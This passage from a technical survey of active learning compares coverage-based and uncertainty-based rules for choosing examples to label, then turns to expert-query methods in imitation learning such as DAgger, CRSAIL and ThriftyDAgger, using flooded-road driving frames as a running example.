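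The developers could also measure coverage on a random sample of the pool. Under Bae and colleagues' limit, a sample of 100,000 estimates the coverage of a fixed set to within 0.9 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the developers choose the set to do well on that same sample, the estimate may be too high. Theorists address this with bounds that hold for all sets of balls at once, and *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) applies such bounds to estimating coverage.

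An error of 0.9 points is acceptable for the average but not for rare inputs. A sample of 100,000 from the driving pool would contain two flood frames on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. Sampling candidates uniformly at each step can also miss rare inputs. *Greedy bi-criteria approximations for k-medians and k-means* (2016) reduces computation by trying only some candidates at each step, but draws them by a scheme similar to k-means++, which favours examples far from the current picks. For floods, running farthest-first on the whole pool is safer, and the computation is feasible.

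### Setting the radius or the number of clusters

Ball coverage becomes random selection if the radius δ is too small. With δ = 0.5, each ball in the pool of seven contains only its own centre, so every candidate ties. If the radius is too large, one label has to represent examples from different classes. With δ = 10, the ball around 1 contains six examples, some dry and some wet.

Yehuda and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on the error rate of a classifier that copies the nearest label:

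error ≤ (1 − share covered) + (1 − purity)

Purity is the share of examples whose ball contains only one class. In the pool of seven, with δ = 1.5 and labels at 1 and 10, the share covered is 5/7 and the purity is 1. The bound on the error is 2/7. The true error is 1/7, because only the flood is misclassified.

Purity depends on labels that the developers don't yet have, so Yehuda and colleagues estimate it by clustering. They run k-means with one cluster per class, treat the clusters as classes, and choose the largest radius at which at least 95% of the balls are pure. Bae and colleagues found that this rule often gave a poor radius and that ProbCover's accuracy was very sensitive to the radius.

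Rare classes also have almost no effect on the rule. Clusters may separate day from night instead of wet roads from floods, and then a ball containing both wet and flooded roads counts as pure. Even with perfect labels, mixed balls around all forty flood frames would lower the purity by only 0.002 percentage points. Developers who already have some labels can check the radius directly by counting how often labelled examples within δ of each other have different labels.

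In *Fermat ProbCover*, Bhusal, Do and colleagues (2026) set the radius by linking every pair of examples closer than ε and tracking how the linked groups grow as ε increases. They look for a value of ε at which most examples belong to a few large groups. In the pool of seven, the groups are 0–3, 10–11 and 30 for any ε from 1 up to 7, where the first two merge. Their stability over this long range suggests that the groups are real, although they may not match the classes.

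Bhusal and colleagues also change the distance so that balls follow the shape of the data. They raise the length of each step along a path through pool examples to a power p, add the results, and use the smallest total over all paths as the distance. With p = 2, the distance from 1 to 3 through 2 is 1² + 1² = 2, while the gap from 3 to 10 becomes 49. A ball with a radius of 1.5², or 2.25, around 1 now covers all four dry roads, so two picks cover six of the seven examples. Finding these paths adds to the computation ProbCover needs, and they recommend the method when labels cost far more than computation.

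MaxHerding needs a width instead of a radius, but the choice matters less because similarity falls gradually. Bae and colleagues use a width of 1 for feature vectors scaled to length 1.

For cluster draws, a simple starting point is to use one cluster for each existing label plus one for each example in the new batch, and to skip clusters that already contain a label. Using more clusters does not always spread the labels evenly. With two clusters, k-means puts the example at 30 in one and the other six examples in the other, so half of the labels go to a single example. TypiClust limits the number of clusters to 500 to avoid empty ones. With that limit, a project with 1,000 labels could take two examples from each cluster, choosing the second as far as possible from the first to avoid labeling nearly the same frame twice.

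## Avoiding outliers and allowing for the label budget

An outlier is an example far from the rest. In the driving pool, it might be a flooded road, a corrupted frame or a frame filmed inside a car wash. All three get high novelty scores, but only the flooded road is worth labeling. Farthest-first selection, usually called core-set selection in papers on deep learning, is especially likely to choose outliers because it always picks the most distant example left. The risk is greatest when the label budget is small, because a handful of bad picks can use it up.

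### Very small budgets

Yehuda and colleagues compared two ways of picking only five points from a set of 600. Farthest-first selection chose only outliers, while ProbCover, their ball-covering rule, chose points from dense regions. Their error bound explains the difference. Covering every point with five balls requires balls so large that most contain several classes, which makes purity close to zero and the bound useless. ProbCover avoids this by leaving some points uncovered.

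Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, tested the established selection rules on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and parts of ImageNet, adding one to ten labels per class in each round. Farthest-first selection and several kinds of uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. The paper's own rule, TypiClust, which picks the densest point of each cluster as its most typical example, did much better.

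The gain was largest when the network also learned from the unlabelled images. When TypiClust chose the ten CIFAR-10 images to label, such a network reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points more than with ten random images. Ten random images miss three or four of the ten classes on average, which must account for some of the gap. But TypiClust also did much better than random sets with one image from each class, so the choice of image within a class mattered too.

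TypiClust still covers the data, since it spreads its labels across clusters. When Hacohen and colleagues removed the clustering and took the most typical images overall, accuracy dropped because those images were nearly identical. It also dropped when they kept the clusters but drew a random image from each.

They then checked whether uncertainty sampling failed only because a barely trained network misjudges its own uncertainty. They trained a second network on all of CIFAR-10's labels and used its uncertainty to choose examples for the first. With few labels, this worked even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling, so hard examples were a bad choice at that stage even when the measure of hardness was good.

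Farthest-first selection seems to work better when some classes are rare. Bae and colleagues thinned out standard image collections until the rarest class had 2% as many images as the most common class. Farthest-first then generally beat random selection, though it had not on the balanced versions. ProbCover's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more labels. Researchers usually leave the test images balanced in such experiments. If Bae and colleagues did so, rare classes counted as much as common ones in the score, and farthest-first's improvement fits the argument for coverage under distribution shift.

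Choosing typical examples does not always work best at small budgets. Bae and colleagues tested selection rules on object detection, where the model has to locate objects as well as name them, with 600 labelled photographs for each rule. Random selection scored 20.7 out of 100, farthest-first 19.3 and TypiClust 18.5. MaxHerding, their smooth version of ball coverage, scored 21.5, but the standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points make its lead over random selection uncertain. The features came from the detector itself and may have suited TypiClust badly. Yehuda and colleagues found that ProbCover did much worse when it measured distances between raw pixels, so rules that favour dense regions evidently depend on good features.

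### Why typical examples come first

Hacohen and colleagues explain their results with a model of two regions that the system learns separately. A fraction p of inputs falls in region 1 and the rest in region 2. With m₁ and m₂ labels in the two regions, the average error is

p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(αm₂)

where E is a learning curve that falls as labels accumulate and α compares the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, region 2 needs ten labels to achieve what one label achieves in region 1.

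Suppose the developers start by matching, with pm labels in region 1 and (1 − p)m in region 2, and consider moving a little of the budget from region 2 to region 1. The average error falls if

p · |E′(pm)| > α(1 − p) · |E′(α(1 − p)m)|

where E′ is the slope of the curve. The left side is the gain in region 1 and the right side the loss in region 2. Hacohen and colleagues give an example in which E(m) is e^(−m), p is 0.8 and α is 0.1. The condition becomes 0.8e^(−0.8m) > 0.02e^(−0.02m), which holds until m reaches about 4.7. Below that budget, extra labels should go to the common, easy region. Above it, that region has little error left to remove, and they should go to the other one.

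The rule is to label the region with the higher product of frequency and learning speed first. An easy region can still be labelled later if it is rare, so the rule favours typical examples rather than merely easy ones.

The three-road model used earlier had no such reversal, because its 1/n curve makes the error infinite when there are no labels. With a curve of 1/(n + 1), the error starts at 1 and the reversal appears. If the developers have three labels, putting all three on dry roads gives an average error of 0.325, while putting one on each kind of road gives 0.5. If they always place the next label where it lowers the average most, the first 15 go to dry and wet roads and the sixteenth goes to a flood. With 900 labels, the best allocation is again close to the one given by the square-root rule.

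All of this assumes that the aim is a low average error. A project has less reason to start with typical examples when rare disasters matter most. If a mistake on a flooded road does 100 times as much harm as one elsewhere, for example, the first label should go to a flooded road.

Hacohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest labelled example. Suppose each labelled example determines the class of everything in a small ball around it. With only a few labels, the best points to label are then those in the densest areas, far enough apart that their balls do not overlap. Once the balls cover the dense regions, only sparse regions remain.

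### Evidence for sparse regions

Kim and Shin recommended the opposite in the same year. Their network was less certain about images in sparse regions, so they designed density-aware core-set selection (DACS) to favour those regions. DACS sorts the pool into four groups by density and runs farthest-first selection within each group. The smaller groups, which tend to be the sparse ones, receive more than a proportional share of the batch. For example, groups holding 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pool would receive about 12%, 19%, 28% and 41% of the labels.

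Kim and Shin started each run with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled examples and added 1,000 at a time. They used CIFAR-10 and a set of about 20,000 drug–protein pairs, where the task is to predict how strongly the drug binds to the protein. The first two rows below give accuracy in percent, and the other rows give mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Farthest-first | DACS |
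|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 87.0 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| Drug–protein, 2,000 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.635 |
| Drug–protein, 4,000 | 0.574 | 0.584 | 0.465 |
| Drug–protein, 5,000 | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.423 |
| Drug–protein, 10,000 | 0.366 | 0.337 | 0.298 |

DACS saved a lot of labels on CIFAR-10 at first, but by 10,000 labels its lead over farthest-first was only 0.6 points. Kim and Shin also found that sampling only from the sparsest part of the pool gave better results than sampling only from the densest part, which gradually became no better than random sampling.

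Both papers measured density in the pool by the average distance to an example's 20 nearest neighbours, so the definition of density cannot explain the disagreement with TypiClust. The DACS method itself uses a faster approximation.

The label budgets were very different. TypiClust's advantage appeared with as few as ten labels in total, while Kim and Shin began with 100 per class. Budget also mattered within their drug–protein task, where farthest-first was worse than random selection at 2,000 and 4,000 labels but better from 5,000 on. Hacohen and colleagues found that TypiClust fell behind other rules at high budgets. In CIFAR-10 tests by Bae and colleagues, MaxHerding led when each round added 100 labels, but two forms of uncertainty sampling overtook it when each round added 1,000.

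The two methods also used different features. TypiClust used features from a network trained without labels, where sparse regions contain images that look unusual. Kim and Shin used features from the classifier they were training, which pulls the images of each class together. Sparse regions then tend to lie between classes, so a rule that favours them is partly a form of uncertainty sampling.

Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with farthest-first selection at three budgets on CIFAR-10. With 100 labels, ProbCover was better. With 1,000 random labels and 1,000 chosen ones, only ProbCover clearly beat random selection. With 5,000 of each, farthest-first beat random selection and ProbCover was the least effective. After the smallest budget, they switched from features learned without labels to the classifier's own features, so differences between the first two results could come from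 the features, the budget or both. Only the budget changed between the second and third results, and the ranking reversed.

The results at the middle budget are the hardest to reconcile with Kim and Shin's. Both teams chose 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 random ones, using the classifier's own features, yet one found a benefit from covering dense regions and the other from favouring sparse ones. Neither the budget nor the source of the features can explain this difference. Both rules may beat random selection near the budget where the advantage shifts from one to the other, and the teams also trained their networks differently. Budget is still the best explanation for the overall pattern, but no fixed number of labels separates "few" from "many". Hacohen and colleagues expect the low-budget stage to last much longer on complicated tasks.

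### Groups that a model cannot learn

More labels do not help if novelty-based selection picks examples from which the model learns nothing. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. They tested eight selection strategies with five models on four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The strategies included several forms of uncertainty sampling, and farthest-first selection on features of the picture, the question or both. None reliably beat random selection, whether the first labelled set was 5% or 50% of the pool.

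To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on the whole labelled pool and recorded the probability the models assigned to each question's correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. The selection rules chose these hard questions heavily in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only when the hard ones ran out. Random selection chose the hard questions in proportion to their share of the pool.

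Mislabelling was too rare to explain so many failures. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 of the unlearnable questions, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading a word in the picture, which the models could not do. Others needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol, or had several acceptable answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many objects. The paper calls these groups collective outliers. Their members resemble one another, so a test for isolated examples would miss them.

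Farthest-first selection on features the model is learning may keep picking collective outliers. The model never learns a useful representation of them, so labelling some may not make the rest less novel. Agents that explore in search of novelty have a related problem with events they can never learn to predict.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variability during training. After they removed half the pool, active learning matched the performance of random selection with a third to half as many labels. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped less still. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, but a project could not use it as a remedy, because finding the questions required labels for the entire pool.

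Whether a group is unlearnable also depends on the model. Current models that handle images and text routinely read words in pictures, so they could learn from many of the questions that the models of 2021 could not. Ambiguous questions would still have no single right answer. A developer who finds that a driving system cannot learn from labelled flood frames should therefore consider a better sensor or model before discarding the frames.

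### Discounting and screening outliers

One common remedy is to multiply a candidate's score by its density in the pool. In the earlier pool of 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30, with a label at 1, density can be measured as the number of examples within 1.5 of a candidate, including itself. Multiplying distance by this count gives 29 for the example at 30 and 20 for the one at 11, so the outlier still comes first. Squaring the count gives 29 and 40, which puts the example at 11 ahead. The result depends on how heavily the developers weight density, and no weight is right for every pool.

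Heavy weighting would also rank the flood frames low, because each of the forty has at most 39 close neighbours, while a motorway frame may have thousands. The developers could instead set a threshold, ignoring candidates with fewer than five close neighbours and treating all the others alike. This would remove a lone corrupted frame but keep the floods. TypiClust similarly skips clusters with fewer than five members, but it starts with the largest clusters that have no label, so it would take a long time to reach a small cluster of floods.

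A threshold wrongly discards the only frame of a flood and wrongly keeps forty frames taken through a muddy lens. Developers can limit the effect of such mistakes by capping the share of each batch that comes from the sparsest part of the pool. DACS also divides its batch by density, but its formula gives small, sparse groups a large share, so a pool with many corrupted frames would need a stricter limit.

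People can tell a flood from a muddy lens, which the scores do not distinguish. Rejecting a frame also takes far less time than marking every vehicle in it. At two seconds each, one person could check 1,000 selected frames in just over half an hour. A sample may be enough to find a recurring problem, since 100 random picks have a better than 99% chance of including at least one frame from a group that makes up 5% of the selection. Karamcheti and colleagues found out what was wrong with their pools by inspecting 100 examples. However, they did not test screening as part of active learning, and a question that looks reasonable to a person can be too hard for the model.

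Density or distance can also be combined with uncertainty. Kim and Shin used DACS to choose more candidates than they needed, then kept those with the highest loss, as predicted by a small added network. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the combination reached 91.2%, against 90.4% for DACS and 89.9% for predicted loss alone. With 2,000 labels, it was slightly worse than DACS. It was also worse on a set of handwritten digits in which every image had two near-copies, scoring 97.0% against 97.6% in the last round. Adding uncertainty seems to help later on, when the model's estimates are better, but not where redundancy is the main problem.

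### Judging a label by what it teaches about expected inputs

A density filter can reject a useful example along with the useless ones. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that a rare input may share features with common ones, so that its label says a lot about theirs. They proposed a score called expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures that effect directly:

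EPIG(x) = average of [H(y\* before) − H(y\* after)]

Here x is the candidate, y\* is the unknown label of an input drawn from expected use, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction for y\*, before and after the model learns the label of x. The average covers many such inputs and the possible labels of x. A frame from inside a car wash scores close to zero if its label would not change any prediction about roads, even if the frame is novel and the model is uncertain about it.

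Bickford Smith and colleagues compared EPIG with BALD, a widely used rule that picks the input whose label should reveal most about the model's parameters. BALD ignores where the system will operate. In an artificial task with two features and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did worse as the pool grew, and with a pool of 100,000 it was far worse than random selection. A larger pool contains more extreme points, which BALD tends to pick. Farthest-first selection should have the same weakness, since it also tends to pick extreme points.

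On three public datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD. Its biggest advantage came in a task where the model had to tell handwritten ones from sevens but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG concentrated on labels that helped with ones and sevens. It still performed well when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew the target inputs from the pool instead of giving it information about expected use. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) had already proposed the score as a defence against distribution shift and outliers, and traces it to work by MacKay in 1992.

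EPIG can still neglect floods, because it averages over the inputs expected in use. Suppose labelling a flood frame would lower the entropy of predictions about floods by 0.53 bits and not change it for other roads, while labelling a dry frame would lower the entropy for dry roads by 0.02 bits. If 1% of roads are flooded and 90% are dry, the flood frame scores 0.005 and the dry frame 0.018. If the developers instead draw the target inputs equally from dry, wet and flooded roads, the flood frame scores about 0.18 and the dry frame about 0.007. EPIG can therefore be used for either matching or coverage, but the developers need unlabelled examples of every condition they want it to cover.

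The score also relies on the model's estimate of what it would learn, which may be poor when there are few labels. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG also does not account for what a label reveals about a model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly the output tends to change with distance.

*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data, which take the labelled examples as input and make predictions without updating their weights. The method can therefore estimate a candidate's value without retraining, by adding the candidate to the input with each possible label in turn and measuring how the predictions change.

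### Changing the rule as labels accumulate

If typical examples help first and uncertain ones later, it makes sense to switch selection rules partway through. SelectAL and TCM are two methods for choosing when to switch. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) criticise both in *Uncertainty Herding*. TCM's switching point comes from extensive experiments and may not carry over to other tasks. SelectAL has to retrain the model many times and hold back labels for testing, and a small project has few labels to spare. When they tried to reproduce SelectAL, it gave inconsistent estimates of whether the budget was low or high.

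Their alternative changes gradually. It extends MaxHerding by weighting each pool example by the model's uncertainty about it, U:

gain(x) = (1/N) Σ U(u) · max(k(u, x) − c(u), 0)

As before, k is similarity and c(u) is the similarity between u and its closest selected example. If U is the same everywhere, the rule is identical to MaxHerding. If k is so narrow that each example covers only itself, the rule selects the most uncertain examples. Two adjustments in each round move it from the first behaviour towards the second:

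1. The method corrects the model's confidence, using some of the labels as a check. It divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the model gives the first class a probability of 0.98. A temperature of 4 lowers that to 0.73. A model with few labels usually needs a high temperature, which makes its uncertainty nearly equal for all examples.
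2. The method sets the width of k to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate.

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland tested the method on five image collections, including ImageNet, with ordinary training and with pretrained models. It matched or beat the best competing rule in nearly every case, at low and high budgets. When the temperature and width were fixed instead of adjusted, the method did worse than MaxHerding with few labels and worse than margin-based uncertainty sampling with many.

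Weighting by uncertainty brings back the problem of confident mistakes. In the pool of seven, with labels at 1 and 10, MaxHerding gives the flooded road at 30 a gain of 1 and the dry road at 3 a gain of 0.86. If the model's uncertainty is 0.1 about the flood and 0.9 about the dry road, the gains become 0.1 and 0.78, and the dry road ranks higher. Correcting the temperature may not help, because the labels used as a check probably include no floods. A team worried about such mistakes could reserve part of every batch for novel examples, regardless of the model's confidence in them.

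## Asking an expert about unfamiliar states

The selection rules described so far choose from a pool that exists before selection starts. A system that controls a car, however, partly determines its own inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, its next camera frame shows the road from slightly too far left.

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert. Each demonstration provides pairs of a state (the situation, such as a car's position, speed and surroundings) and an action (what the expert did there, such as turning the wheel by two degrees). The learner uses these pairs to fit a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, the learner trains on the demonstrations and never consults the expert again.

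### How errors compound

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations contain few states near the edge of the road. A policy that copies the driver well still makes small errors, and one of them can take the car somewhere the driver never went. With no example to follow there, the policy is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from the states in the demonstrations.

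Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

On each of the T steps, the policy has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake. After that, it may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

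With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 100, which is the most that 100 steps can cost, so it is uninformative here. Direct calculation shows that, on average, the policy fails on about 37 of the 100 steps if its first mistake ruins every step from then on, and on one if it recovers from each mistake immediately.

### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

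1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uεT + a constant

Here ε is the error rate on states from the learner's own runs, and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove the main term, Ross and colleagues consider a run in which the policy hands control to the expert partway through, then postpone the handover one step at a time. Each postponement adds cost only if the policy and the expert would act differently at that step. Such a disagreement has probability ε on average and adds at most u, so T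 postponements add at most uεT. With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, this bound is 1 instead of 100.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because the two error rates refer to different states. The learner's own runs include skids and wheels on the verge, which are harder to fit than steady driving. If its error rate on these runs is 5%, the main term is 5. The value of u matters even more. An expert can steer a car back from the verge, but when a mistake is irreversible, such as driving into deep water, u can be as large as T and the bound is again εT².

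DAgger is a form of matching, since it gathers states in the same proportions as the learner meets them. Most of those states are repetitive. A policy that acts ten times a second produces 36,000 states an hour, and the expert has to label them all, even if nearly every one shows the car in the middle of a dry lane. Novelty can be used to choose which states the expert labels.

### What demonstrations alone can achieve

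Later theory makes behaviour cloning look better in some settings and much worse in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies trained with log loss, which is −log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that one rule applies at every step, and that the learner can represent that rule. The learner then falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to T/n, where T is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of demonstrations. The older analysis gave T²/n. A task twice as long therefore needs twice as many demonstrations for the same guarantee, not four times as many.

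This does not contradict the εT² bound, which takes the error rate as given. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so training with log loss can produce a smaller ε. Foster and colleagues also proved that consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions about the possible policies. They still expect it to help in practice, for reasons the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

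Their result requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly, which is possible for a chess move but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that on some tasks the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with T. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and disturbances to the system die away by themselves. An error that grows by 10% a step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

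More complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this result. Plain copying can too, if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently "spread" over the states around the expert's usual path. This second exception is a theoretical argument for coverage. In driving, for example, demonstrations that include small departures from the middle of the lane also show how to return to it.

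### CRSAIL: asking about states far from any label

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduces CRSAIL, a method that applies nearest-neighbour novelty to DAgger.

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run it for some calibration episodes without asking for labels. For every state it reaches, measure the distance to the K-th nearest state that has an expert label.
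3. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest, and set the threshold R to the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The developers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the current policy for a whole episode. Afterwards, ask the expert for the right action in every state whose distance is greater than R.
5. Add the labels, update the policy, and go back to step 4 with the same R.

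With 999 calibration distances and α = 0.1, R is the 900th smallest, so about a tenth of the calibration states lie beyond it. Setting a threshold by rank is called conformal prediction. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a few extreme distances barely affect it. If later states came from the same source as the calibration states, and their order carried no information, at least a fraction 1 − α of them would fall within R and need no label.

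Neither condition holds here, because the policy keeps changing and each state depends on the one before. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore treat the guarantee as an idealised reference. Even if it held exactly, it would limit only how often the expert has to answer, not how often the policy errs.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues also set α surprisingly high, at 0.93 or 0.95. More than nine in ten of the first policy's calibration states then lie beyond the threshold R, so CRSAIL starts out much like DAgger. It saves labels later, as the labelled set grows and more of the learner's states fall close to it. R stays fixed to preserve this saving. When they recalibrated it periodically, R shrank along with the distances and the rate of questions stopped falling.

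They tested CRSAIL on three simulated robots: a cart balancing a double pendulum, an arm pushing a cylinder to a target ("Pusher"), and a one-legged hopper. The experts were policies that had already learned the tasks by trial and error. They compared CRSAIL with DAgger, EnsembleDAgger, and the method that Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) introduced in *ThriftyDAgger*. The last two look for disagreement among several separately trained policies. The table gives averages over 25 runs per task, with labels as a percentage of DAgger's total and reward as a percentage of the expert's.

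| | DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, labels | 100 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Pendulum, peak reward | 108.9 | 104.5 | 104.2 | 107.6 |
| Pusher, labels | 100 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Pusher, peak reward | 103.8 | 104.5 | 97.4 | 103.5 |
| Hopper, labels | 100 | 86.2 | 27.6 | 36.7 |
| Hopper, peak reward | 107.2 | 112.1 | 98.4 | 102.2 |

The rewards are the highest each run reached at any time, so they may overstate how good the final policy was. CRSAIL did reach at least 95% of the expert's reward in every run on the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 runs on the hopper.

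The savings over DAgger are large partly because DAgger kept labelling every state long after it had learned the task. To first reach the expert's level, CRSAIL needed about 11% as many labels as DAgger on the pendulum, 45% on Pusher and 63% on the hopper. A team that stops labelling once the policy is good enough should expect savings closer to these.

On the hopper task, CRSAIL used a third more expert labels than ThriftyDAgger. The expert on this task usually falls over after a few hops, so its demonstrations include both good states and failing ones. A state can therefore be close to several labelled examples even when the robot is about to fall.

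CRSAIL also measures how far each state in an episode is from the states labeled before that episode began, so the expert may have to label many near-duplicates. Updating the distances after each pick, as farthest-first selection does, would probably require fewer labels.

The expert answers questions after the episode, so it doesn't have to be ready to take over, but it also can't prevent a crash. This suits a simulator where the expert is a program. A human driver may find it hard to give the right steering angle for a recorded skid.

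### Letting the expert take over

Other methods put the expert in control while the task is running. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* describes RND-DAgger, which uses the distillation error to measure novelty. The expert takes over when the error exceeds a threshold and keeps control until the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps. This minimum period prevents control from switching rapidly between the expert and the learner.

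In a racing game, RND-DAgger handed control to the expert 368 times, compared with 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger and 3,437 for LazyDAgger. All three finished about 94% or 95% of laps. In a maze, RND-DAgger reached the goal 72% of the time, compared with 63% and 58% for the other two. On a simulated running robot, it made more handovers than LazyDAgger, 708 compared with 312. Handovers measure how often the expert was interrupted, not how many labels the expert gave, since each method collected a fixed number of expert actions per round. Some of the reduction in handovers must also come from the minimum period of expert control rather than from the use of novelty.

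The two rival methods compare the policy's action with the expert's, so in the versions tested the expert has to keep choosing actions even when the policy is in control. Comparing actions also confuses ignorance with having more than one good option. If a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, two competent policies may disagree about a state that both have seen many times. Measuring how novel a state is avoids both problems.

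In a separate test with a human expert, RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the expert watches throughout and decides when to intervene, and it took much less of the expert's time. But RND-DAgger requires someone to take control the moment the threshold is crossed, which could be dangerous in a real car at speed.

### Familiar states where a mistake is costly

A learner can need more labels for a familiar state if that state leaves little room for error. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a spoon close to someone's mouth, where a small mistake matters even if the robot has seen many such states. Driving through a narrow gap between parked cars presents the same difficulty.

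In the earlier bound, K · d(x, z), K is larger in the gap than on an open road because a few centimetres change the right steering angle more there. Labels in the gap therefore need to be closer together, but CRSAIL applies one threshold everywhere. Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding the similarity of actions to the distance.

ThriftyDAgger adds a second signal, risk, which is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task from its current state. The human takes over if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. Novelty must be able to trigger a handover alone because the risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike those used to train it. The developers choose what share of steps should trigger a handover, and the method sets both thresholds from the scores of states the robot has already visited. Hoque and colleagues use "novelty" to mean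 the variance among the actions of several policies, which is closer to a measure of uncertainty than to one of distance or density.

They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The trained policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal reduced this to 49. Behaviour cloning succeeded in only 24, even with extra demonstrations containing roughly as many actions as the human had supplied to the interactive methods. The number of labels evidently wasn't all that mattered; where they came from did too.

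The evidence for the risk signal is weaker than the equal scores suggest. In successful training episodes, the human supplied an average of 44 actions with both signals, 35 without novelty and 8 without risk. Removing risk therefore also removed most of the labels, which could explain much of the drop. The evidence for novelty is more convincing because the version without it had nearly as much data as the full method.

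*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold by observing failures. When the robot is uncertain, it displays the action it plans to take. A teacher can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel a wrong plan with the command it would fulfill. For example, if the robot was told to pick up the red block but plans to pick up the blue one, its plan is a correct demonstration for "pick up the blue block". The method uses the teacher's responses to track how often the robot fails at each level of uncertainty, and adjusts the threshold so that the robot asks in a chosen share of the cases where it would fail.

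Most of the expert's verdicts are on states where the learner is uncertain, so confident mistakes go unseen. ASkDAgger also queries the expert on a random 10% or 20% of cases and fits a curve to estimate the outcomes of the rest. In a test on handwritten digits with a target of 90%, it caught 89.9% of failures, but only 62.8% when Luijkx and colleagues left out the estimated outcomes.

On simulated tasks with objects on a table, ASkDAgger did at least as well as ThriftyDAgger and an older method, SafeDAgger, with far fewer demonstrations from the teacher. But if approving and relabelling are counted as taking as much effort as demonstrating, ASkDAgger required the most effort of the methods. In a real assembly task, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds and demonstrating one took 7.0, but the robot's movements and processing brought the totals to about 37 and 40 seconds. Approving therefore mainly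 reduced the teacher's effort rather than the total time.

### How varied the demonstrations should be

Variety in the states can come from the world or from the expert. If a gust of wind pushes the car sideways and the driver steers back, the learner gets a new state with a correct action. A driver who weaves also produces new states, but some of the recorded actions are the ones that caused the weaving. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, argue that more varied states do not always help, because the variety may come with inconsistent actions.

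They tested this with a simulated arm that places a square nut on a peg, using demonstrations from a scripted expert. In some sets of demonstrations they added random disturbances to the arm's movement, and in others they added noise to the expert's actions, at levels chosen to spread the states equally widely. The table gives behaviour cloning's success rate, in percent, when the test itself included disturbances of size 0.2.

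| Disturbance, or equivalent expert noise | Disturbed, 200 demonstrations | Noisy expert, 200 | Disturbed, 50 demonstrations | Noisy expert, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27 | 34 | 17 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 58 | 31 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 82 | 73 | 70 | 49 |
| 0.3 | 54 | not tested | 65 | not tested |
| 0.4 | 48 | not tested | 40 | not tested |

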